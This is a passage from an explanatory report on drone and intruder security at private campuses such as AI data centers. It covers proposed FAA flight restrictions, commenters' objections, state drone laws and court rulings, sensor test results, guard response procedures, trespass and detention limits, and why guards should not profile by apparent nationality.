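The restriction's ceiling is also low. Witnesses at Langley put the drones at 1,500 feet or higher, so this kind of restriction would not have covered them. The FAA considers a higher limit unnecessary because most small drones are already barred from flying above 400 feet. A pilot who ignores that rule would break the law but not violate the flight restriction.

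Anyone flying under Part 107 with the required pilot certificate could still cross a standard restriction after giving notice, as could approved delivery companies, agricultural sprayers and government agencies. The site manager would receive the pilot's name and phone number, the drone's Remote ID serial number and the approximate time, but couldn't refuse permission. The proposal wouldn't stop the pilot from filming on the way. At 30 miles an hour, a drone takes a minute to cross a campus half a mile wide, long enough to film a lot of equipment. The restriction would mainly keep out hobbyists, drones without Remote ID and pilots who want to linger.

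The FAA acknowledges that a restriction might not deter people who mean harm or deliberately ignore the rules. It argues that the main benefit is keeping careful pilots away, so that guards and police can concentrate on whoever is left. This is reasonable. Suppose that 50 drones fly over a campus in a year, one of them on reconnaissance. If a restriction kept away 40 of the harmless ones, reconnaissance would account for 1 in 10 flights instead of 1 in 50. Guards would waste less time on harmless flights, but the reconnaissance flight would still take place.

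The benefit of a restriction depends on whether guards can tell which drones have permission. They could compare a drone's Remote ID signal with the list of notices, and the FAA is considering an approved list of serial numbers that would make this faster. A drone that broadcasts nothing would be in violation unless the FAA had authorized it, but the violation would not show who sent it.

### What commenters want changed

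The FAA extension notice lists docket entries that include correspondence with the data center company QTS and records of meetings hosted by two information technology industry groups. The entries show that the industry was interested in the rule, but they give only document titles, not the industry's positions.

Technology companies have differing interests in these restrictions. CCIA (2026), a trade association for internet and computing companies, supports protecting critical infrastructure, but its comment mostly concerns drone delivery, which some of its members want to offer. It argues that companies making thousands of deliveries a day can't file a notice for each flight, and asks for a single standing notice for each restricted area. Sites would then follow individual flights through Remote ID, including a version that works over the internet. This would probably suit a data center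 with good software, and automatic notices should contain fewer mistakes. A small site with one guard and a basic receiver could find it harder to tell a delivery from an intrusion.

VAI (2026), which represents the helicopter industry and other vertical-flight operators, also supports the FAA's aim of protecting sensitive facilities. In The Maritime Executive's *Ports Call for More Authority to Restrict Drones*, the port industry's association asks for broader powers.

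Four civil liberties groups, the ACLU, CDT, EFF and EPIC, raise the most detailed objections on behalf of journalists in *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union, Center for Democracy & Technology* (2026). They accept that drones threaten some facilities and approve of several proposed limits, including the property-line boundary and the five-year term. But they name data centers among the private businesses that could use a restriction to avoid scrutiny. One of their examples is a Texas hobbyist whose drone pictures showed pig's blood flowing from a slaughterhouse into a waterway, which led to criminal charges.

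The main complaint about the exception for crossing drones is that it suits deliveries but not reporting. A journalist may need to hover, and a company that gets advance notice can switch off whatever it doesn't want filmed. If the Vineland site had had a standard restriction when Floodlight flew over its gas generators, the reporters would have had to warn the company and then leave as quickly as practicable, or film from outside the boundary. The FAA recognizes that First Amendment activity may require a longer stay and has asked for suggestions, but it hasn't proposed an exception for it.

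ACLU, CDT, EFF and EPIC want the FAA to count lost newsgathering against each restriction, and to reject the idea that photography is itself a security risk. The first request seems sensible, because the FAA already plans to weigh the cost to delivery companies. The second goes too far. David Headley filmed hotels and other targets in Mumbai before the 2008 attacks there, although the groups call the evidence that terrorists take photographs before an attack "limited to non-existent". The groups are right that most photographers are harmless and that a company may cite security to hide pollution. The FAA could deal with this by requiring applicants to explain exactly what a picture would help an attacker do.

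The New York attorney general's office asked for more time to comment, and the FAA granted an extension within a week. NASEO, which represents state and territorial energy offices, welcomed a process for restricting drone flights over fixed sites.

### State laws on flying over and filming infrastructure

Many states have passed their own laws without waiting for the FAA. CCIA cites laws in nine of them, including Texas, Florida, Arkansas, Arizona and Nevada. Nevada makes it a crime to fly a drone within 500 feet horizontally or 250 feet vertically of a "critical facility" without the owner's consent. Arkansas requires the owner's written consent to record critical infrastructure with a drone. Arizona's narrower law applies to someone who photographs or loiters near a critical facility to further another crime.

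State limits on how close drones may fly to infrastructure could conflict with the federal rule. FAA rules might let a delivery drone cross a restricted area, but the drone could still break Nevada law by flying too close. CCIA wants the FAA to state explicitly that its rule overrides these state limits. The conflict is real, but CCIA overstates the evidence on cost by using a study of regulatory compliance in general to support a claim about differences between states.

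The FAA claims exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace, but it has said that state laws with other aims, such as privacy, would probably stand if they don't impair drones' reasonable use of airspace. A ban on spying with a drone is therefore legally safer than a ban on flying below a certain height, although courts haven't distinguished the two so clearly.

The leading case concerns the Texas drone surveillance law and a second Texas law, which prohibits flying below 400 feet over certain critical infrastructure. In 2022 a federal district judge ruled for the press photographers and journalist who had challenged both laws, but the appeals court reversed that decision the following year in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*. It held that:

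- the flight ban regulates where drones go, not speech, so it doesn't violate the First Amendment;
- the surveillance law does affect newsgathering, but the state's interest in privacy is strong enough to justify it;
- federal aviation law doesn't prevent states from regulating drones in this area at all.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The Fifth Circuit's ruling rejected a challenge to the laws as a whole, so a journalist prosecuted in Texas for a particular flight could still raise a First Amendment defense. The ruling binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

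A federal court in Massachusetts reached a different result in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017). The city had banned drone flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission. Because federal rules keep most drones below 400 feet, this left pilots with almost nowhere to fly, and the judge struck the ban down. Newton's rule covered the whole city, though, so the decision is a weak guide to how a court would treat a ban limited to a few power plants.

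State law might help the hypothetical Texas campus sooner than the FAA could. At the time of the lawsuit, the Texas flight ban's list of critical infrastructure included fenced or marked power plants and substations but not data centers. The operator could therefore already ask the police to act on a hobbyist's low flight over the campus's power plant. The ban exempts commercial flights that follow FAA rules, so it has much the same gap as the federal proposal.

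The surveillance law could cover the training halls as well, since it applies to private property in general. It also lets the owner sue for a civil penalty of $5,000 for the images from a single episode, or $10,000 if the pilot discloses them. But the company would first have to find the pilot. It would then have to show why the pilot was filming, because the statute doesn't define surveillance.

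State protection may also change once the federal process begins. Florida wrote its 2017 infrastructure law to lapse 60 days after a section 2209 process took effect. A data center operator that relies on a state law should check for a similar clause, because the state ban could end before the FAA decides on the site's application.

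## Responding to a drone or an intruder at a private campus

Guards at a private campus can notice a drone or an intruder early, get people and sensitive work out of the way, and give the police enough detail to find whoever is responsible. How well they do this depends mostly on preparation. They can't bring down a drone or order someone on a public road to stop filming.

### Before anything happens

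The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency, advises operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025) recommends first learning which drones have an ordinary reason to be nearby. A security team can ask the FAA's district office about delivery routes, hobby clubs about their usual takeoff spots, and local government about events. Owners of nearby power lines, pipelines and railroads may also use drones to inspect them. The company itself may use drones for roof inspections or construction filming, and guards may not know about those flights if another department hired the pilot.

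Guards can learn what normal drone traffic looks like from a few months of Remote ID logs and camera footage. If 40 drones pass in a month and 35 match a known operator, for example, guards have five flights to look into.

The security manager should also talk to the local police before there is an emergency. Some useful questions are:

- Has any officer completed the federal detection certification? The online course takes only about an hour, according to WaterISAC's *U.S. Federal Government Issues New Rule* (2026), from the water industry's security group, so even a small department could manage it.
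- Who can look up a drone's serial number at 2 a.m.? The FAA has a tool called DiSCVR that matches serial numbers to registration records, but only law enforcement can request a search. Most departments have to go through an FAA agent or a regional intelligence center.
- How long would a patrol car take to arrive, and what would the dispatcher need to hear before sending one?
- What must a trespass notice contain before officers will enforce it?

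The police may need help with the technology. *Drones* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the local agencies GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. The FAA has since finished its lookup tool and shown officers how to use it, but GAO still lists a related Homeland Security app as unfinished. A guard who calls the police should therefore be ready to give the pilot's location as a street address or landmark as well as coordinates.

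The FBI is more useful for spotting patterns. A local officer may see one odd photographer, while an FBI field office might know that the photographer's car has stopped at three other campuses. Field offices have coordinators who work with private companies, and the security manager should have the local coordinator's direct number. CISA's regional advisors can help with the plan.

CISA's *Protect Critical Infrastructure and Public Gatherings* recommends identifying likely launch spots on and near the property, adding drones to the emergency plan and writing a procedure for a drone that comes down. Its statement that state and local police can't use counter-drone equipment is out of date. CISA also suggests "No Drone Zone" signs where state or local law restricts takeoff or landing. PNNL, a national laboratory that advises infrastructure operators, recommends signs around the facility more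 generally. A company can use signs to tell people not to launch from its land, but they don't close the airspace above it. Guards need to know this, or they may threaten a pilot who is flying legally.

### Choosing sensors

| Sensor | What it reports | Common false or unhelpful alarms | Independent test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote ID receiver | The drone's identifier and position, and the location of its control station or takeoff point | Lawful drones passing by, including the company's own | The FAA is still asking for data on range |
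| Radar | Position, speed and path of a moving object | Birds, cars and ordinary aircraft | Three radars found the drone in 53% to 65% of trials |
| Visible-light or thermal camera | A picture that may show the type of drone and what it carries | Birds and distant aircraft crossing the view | One camera, working with a radar, found the drone in 51% of trials |
| Acoustic sensor | The sound of motors and propellers | Probably fans, generators, traffic and wind | None in the federal results below |

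Checking a drone's Remote ID is the cheapest first step. According to *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a standard message includes the control station's latitude, longitude and altitude. A guard could use the altitude to judge whether to look for the pilot in a parking lot or on a roof.

Radar can detect a drone that broadcasts nothing, but someone still has to identify the object. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019) treats cameras and acoustic sensors mainly as ways to check what radar or radio equipment has found.

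The best public test results come from a Homeland Security laboratory that has evaluated radars and radio receivers since 2021. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate's *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025) gives several examples without naming the products. One short-range radar located the drone at least once in 65% of flights and gave its correct position 54% of the time the drone was in line of sight. It correctly classified what it detected in only 20 of 132 attempts (15%), so a guard relying on it alone would often know that something was there but not what it was. Another radar located the drone in 53% of flights but gave its correct position only 5.9% of the time the drone was in view.

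None of these results includes a false-alarm rate. This is a serious omission, because a radar that sounded an alert for every bird could still score well. A buyer should insist on a trial of several weeks on the campus and count the false alarms. Some products may not finish the trial. When the FAA tested equipment at five airports, only 62% of the detection systems completed the program, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*.

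The fastest device in the Homeland Security examples was a receiver that picks up drones' radio signals. It located half of the drones it found within 3 seconds of their coming into view. However, equipment that reads control signals is legally risky for a private company. A Remote ID receiver is a different product, so its buyer shouldn't expect the same performance.

Data centers are also difficult places to install sensors. The FAA warns that air-conditioning equipment and electric motors close to a sensor can make its direction readings inaccurate, and data centers have a lot of both. According to the Homeland Security laboratory, a 10-decibel rise in background radio noise in a stadium was likely to cut a receiver's range to about 30% of normal. The company should therefore survey possible sensor locations with the cooling fans and generators running.

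For most campuses, a Remote ID receiver and good cameras are a sensible first purchase. Radar makes sense if their logs then show repeated flights that nobody can explain and the company is willing to pay someone to watch the screen, though no sensor can show why someone is flying a drone. CISA wants drone alerts to go into a site's existing process for handling incidents, according to Resilience Media (2026). On a campus, that could mean sending them to the desk that handles door alarms.

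### How much time guards have

Suppose that a drone comes into view 2 kilometers away and flies straight toward the campus at 15 meters per second, or about 34 miles an hour:

2,000 / 15 ≈ 133 seconds

If the police are ten minutes away and someone calls them immediately, they arrive nearly eight minutes after the drone. For them to arrive at the same time as the drone, guards would need to detect it 9 kilometers away (15 meters per second × 600 seconds). Only one of the 13 radars on the Homeland Security laboratory's list has an advertised range that long.

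The call will normally come later than that. This timeline uses the 31-second median delay of the faster radar in the tests and assumes the guard needs 30 seconds for each of the next two steps.

| Seconds | Event | Drone's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drone comes into view | 2,000 meters |
| 31 | The radar gives its first position | 1,535 meters |
| 61 | The guard finds the drone with a camera | 1,085 meters |
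| 91 | The guard calls the police and warns outdoor crews | 635 meters |
| 133 | The drone arrives | 0 meters |
| 691 | The police arrive | Unknown |

The other radar's median delay was 122 seconds, which would leave the guard 11 seconds. The test drones didn't fly this exact path, so these figures are a rough guide.

The police will be too late to protect the campus, but they may still catch the pilot. CISA's *Recognize Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2025), a poster for security staff, gives a typical battery life of 20 to 30 minutes. If the pilot launched from the 2-kilometer mark and used a full 20-minute battery, the drone would land 1,200 seconds after launch, more than eight minutes after the police arrived. If it filmed for one minute and went straight back, it would land after about 326 seconds, and the pilot could be gone before the police arrived. The patrol car should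 go to the pilot's location, if anyone knows it, rather than the front gate.

### What to do about a drone

Two minutes is too short to find a manager and ask for permission. Guards need authority to take these steps themselves:

1. Confirm it. Check the Remote ID receiver, the list of expected flights and a flight-tracking site, and point a camera at the object. If it's still unexplained after 30 seconds, treat it as a drone for now.
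2. Protect people and sensitive work. Bring outdoor crews under cover, pause crane lifts, close the loading dock and cover any open crates.
3. Record it. Film it with a building in the frame. Note the time, direction, type, size, color and anything it carries, and describe what it does.
4. Look for the operator. Check the likely launch spots with cameras first, then nearby windows, balconies and rooftops.
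5. Report it. Call the police with the pilot's location or the direction in which the drone left.
6. Keep the evidence. Save the original video and sensor logs before the system overwrites them.

Guards should keep the response low-key. CISA's poster warns that some pilots fly over sensitive areas to see how security staff react. Closing a dock door reveals little, while sending every patrol to the same fence shows an observer how many guards there are and where they came from.

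#### Talking to the pilot

The pilot will often be someone like the man in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026), who wanted video of a Houston church and faced charges. CISA advises security staff to consult the police and decide carefully whether to approach the pilot. If the pilot is willing to talk, CISA suggests asking what the flight is for and whether the drone can avoid the facility.

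The Homeland Security laboratory warns that a long conversation can distract the pilot and make the drone fly erratically, and that a pilot who intends an attack may attack sooner when someone approaches. If the drone is carrying something unexplained, guards should keep their distance and leave the pilot to the police. Otherwise, they can ask the pilot to land first and explain afterwards.

Watching a possible pilot from a distance is still much better than ignoring them. If the Langley guard who saw a man with a remote control had photographed the man's license plate, investigators might have learned more from the photo than from another night of watching lights in the sky.

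#### Deciding whom to tell

CISA sorts drone incidents into three groups. If a flight is harmless or authorized, guards log it as part of the site's normal traffic. If it's odd but there's little sign of a crime, they log it, tell colleagues and watch for a repeat. If they suspect a crime, they call the police and prepare a detailed summary. When nobody can explain a flight still in progress, it's safer to call the police first and classify it later.

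Some of CISA's warning signs, such as flying after dark or lacking a Remote ID signal, are weak evidence of reconnaissance on their own, because many hobbyists fly in the evening and the smallest drones don't have to broadcast. Following the fence line or appearing whenever a sensitive delivery arrives is much stronger evidence, because few innocent operators would do either repeatedly. That pattern is also worth reporting to the FBI.

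CISA's poster also recommends reporting a suspicious drone to the FAA's regional operations center. The FAA's online incident form is only for police and public safety officials, according to the agency's *Understanding Your Authority*, so a company should ask the responding officer to submit it.

#### If the drone comes down

Guards shouldn't pick up a drone that has landed or crashed. CISA's *Safe Handling Considerations for Downed Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) recommends securing the area, documenting key details and waiting for the police before anyone handles it. Pulling out the memory card to see what the pilot filmed could damage evidence and create legal trouble for the company.

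CISA's poster lists an unattended drone on the ground as a warning sign and advises treating a suspicious one as a possible bomb. For a store-bought quadcopter carrying up to 3 pounds, it gives a mandatory evacuation distance of 70 feet and a preferred distance of at least 1,200 feet. A circle with the larger radius covers about 104 acres, which could be the whole campus. Most drones that come down will be hobbyists' drones that crashed by accident, so the company should decide in advance who can order a large evacuation and what that person needs to know first.

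#### Keeping usable evidence

The clocks on cameras and sensors have to agree. An airliner flying at 500 miles an hour covers 25 miles in three minutes, so a camera clock that is three minutes off could lead an analyst to match a light to the wrong aircraft. The company should keep untouched copies of the files and a list of everyone who has handled them. Guards' notes should separate what they saw ("white light, moving left, about 20 seconds") from what they concluded ("drone").

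### Photographers and trespassers

If someone is on foot or in a car, the guard should first establish where the property line is. Filming a campus from a public road is generally lawful, and the public right-of-way often includes a strip of grass beyond the pavement. Guards should carry a map of the right-of-way. They can watch, write down the license plate, politely ask whether the person needs help, and offer the company press office's number. They can't order a person on public land to stop filming, hand over a camera or delete anything.

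A private guard who deletes a visitor's pictures, as police at Pearl Harbor once did, could face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Deleting them would also destroy the best evidence of what interested the photographer.

#### Warnings and trespass notices

Trespass is a matter of state law, and it often depends on whether the person had notice to keep out. In Texas, for example, notice can be a spoken warning, a fence obviously meant to keep people out, a visible sign, or purple paint on trees or posts. Good fences and signs help in court because they make it harder for an intruder to claim they took a wrong turn.

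A guard who finds someone on company land should say that it is private property, ask the person to leave and point out the way. Many people will apologize and go. If someone refuses, the guard should call the police.

A trespass notice is a written order that bars a named person from returning to a property. It should identify the property, give the date and the issuer's name, and record how the person received it. Police will often deliver the notice or witness its delivery, which helps if the person later denies having seen it. The notice does not apply to the public road outside.

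Wu's return to Whiteman after a warning was central to the case. A private company can build a similar case by clearly warning a person not to enter, though not by warning them against photography. Someone who climbs the fence a week after receiving that notice would struggle to claim that they entered by accident.

#### Limits on detaining people

In most states, private guards have roughly the same arrest powers as any other private citizen, but those powers vary a great deal by state. California lets a private person make an arrest for any offense committed in that person's presence, which can include simple trespass. Texas limits such arrests to felonies and offenses against the public peace. Laws that let shop staff briefly hold a suspected shoplifter don't cover someone who has only walked across a parking lot.

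A guard who holds someone without legal grounds can expose the company to a claim for false imprisonment, or for battery if the guard uses force. The safest general policy is for guards to observe from a safe distance and call the police, and not to chase anyone off the property. A local lawyer should write the exceptions for cases such as a person attacking someone or breaking into a data hall.

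#### Records that help an investigator

The most useful record is often the person's first explanation, in their own words. Zeng's changing story stood out only because border officers had interviewed him more than once. If a guard writes "says he is looking for the lake" and the same person tells another guard a month later that he inspects power lines, an investigator can follow up on the discrepancy.

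Guards should also record:

- the exact place and time, marked on the property map;
- what the camera was pointing at, if they could see;
- the route in and out, the vehicle and any companions;
- every warning, who gave it and how the person responded.

Investigators at the three bases chosen for the new B-21 bomber share such details with each other directly and early, according to Brading. A company with several campuses can do the same, but it should share only facts. A guess could lead staff at the next campus to treat an innocent photographer as a spy.

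### Why guards should not act on apparent nationality

A guard can't tell nationality from a face or an accent, and millions of Americans have Chinese ancestry. The best argument for paying extra attention to Chinese visitors is that China has a strong interest in American AI, so Chinese nationality might slightly raise the odds that someone is gathering information. But even a passport would be very weak evidence that an intelligence service had sent a visitor, because nearly all Chinese visitors have nothing to do with one.

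Guards can find more collectors by watching what people do than by questioning those who look Chinese. In an invented example, 1,000 people stop near a campus fence in one year, and guards think that 50 of them look Chinese. Three of the 1,000, a Chinese national and two hired locals, are collecting information for a foreign service. Guards who question everyone who looks Chinese will bother 49 people for no reason and miss both locals. Twenty of the 1,000, including two of the three collectors, try a door, come back after a warning or photograph locks and cameras. Guards who focus on those 20 instead will deal with fewer people and find one more collector. This works only if collectors behave differently from tourists, and a careful one who drives past once would escape notice under either policy.

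People who carry out reconnaissance or sabotage for others are often not obviously foreign. David Headley, who scouted the Mumbai targets, was an American citizen. Dylan Earl, a young Englishman, organized a 2024 arson attack on a London warehouse for Russia's Wagner Group, using other local men. Jinchao Wei, the American sailor convicted of espionage, already had access to his ship. Guards looking for foreigners at the fence could easily miss a contractor with a valid badge who is photographing server racks.

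Profiling can also break the law. Federal law prohibits most employers from discriminating by race or national origin, and another federal statute, Section 1981, prohibits racial discrimination in contracts, which can protect contractors as well as employees. Federal protection is less clear for a stranger at the fence, who might have to rely on state civil rights law or sue over an unlawful detention. Some government contracts and export rules require companies to check citizenship, but that is a job for the staff who handle hiring and access, and it gives a guard no reason to question someone over their appearance.

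CISA's indicators for drone pilots all concern conduct, such as hiding, running away or trying to conceal the equipment. Air Force investigators took the same approach with Wu, according to Brading. Guards shouldn't use a person's appearance to choose whom to suspect, though they can include it when they describe a particular suspect to the police.

### How responses fail, and how to find out

In October 2025, several North Dakota agencies spent three hours working through a simulated drone attack on a hockey crowd. Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* (2025) reports that the exercise showed how such an attack could overwhelm local, state and federal responders. A data center would probably learn more from a more ordinary scenario, with one drone and one photographer during a night shift. CISA offers free discussion exercises that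 include drone incidents, but a discussion can't test whether staff would notice a drone.

For a live test, the company can hire a certified pilot to make six legal flights over two weeks at times the guards don't know. The organizer should tell the police dispatcher and the company's FAA contact beforehand. Comparing the pilot's log with the guards' log will show several kinds of failure.

**Unlogged sightings.** If guards recorded only four of the six flights, they either didn't see the other two or didn't log them. Interviews can show which. Guards often stop logging when nobody reads the log, so someone should review it every week. Sharing the log also helps. Water utilities regularly report overflights and drones found on their property to their industry's security group, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Three Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Security Guidance Products*.

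**False alarms.** Some entries will describe drones when the hired pilot was on the ground. The organizer can check these against flight-tracking data, as Metabunk's users did for Wright-Patterson. If a guard has to check 200 radar alerts a night at 30 seconds each, he or she will spend 100 minutes on them and will probably start ignoring them.

The organizer should time the gap between the first sighting and the call to the police. In the earlier example, the drone flies 900 meters for every minute of delay. A common cause of delay is a rule that guards must ask a supervisor, who then asks a manager. The FAA says that prompt reports from the police improve its chances of taking enforcement action.

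**Illegal jamming.** The exercise organizer can tell the shift leader that a contractor has a jammer in his truck and is offering to use it. The shift leader should refuse, because jamming is a federal crime for a private company. The company should also check its own equipment, since the FAA's 2019 guide warns that some detection systems have built-in countermeasures that the supplier has switched off but not removed.

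The photographer's part of the exercise needs two actors whom the guards don't know. Each films from the public road one evening and steps over the property line on another. If the actors follow the same script but differ in apparent ethnicity, the organizer can see whether the guards treat them alike. The organizer can also see whether anyone tries to take an actor's phone.
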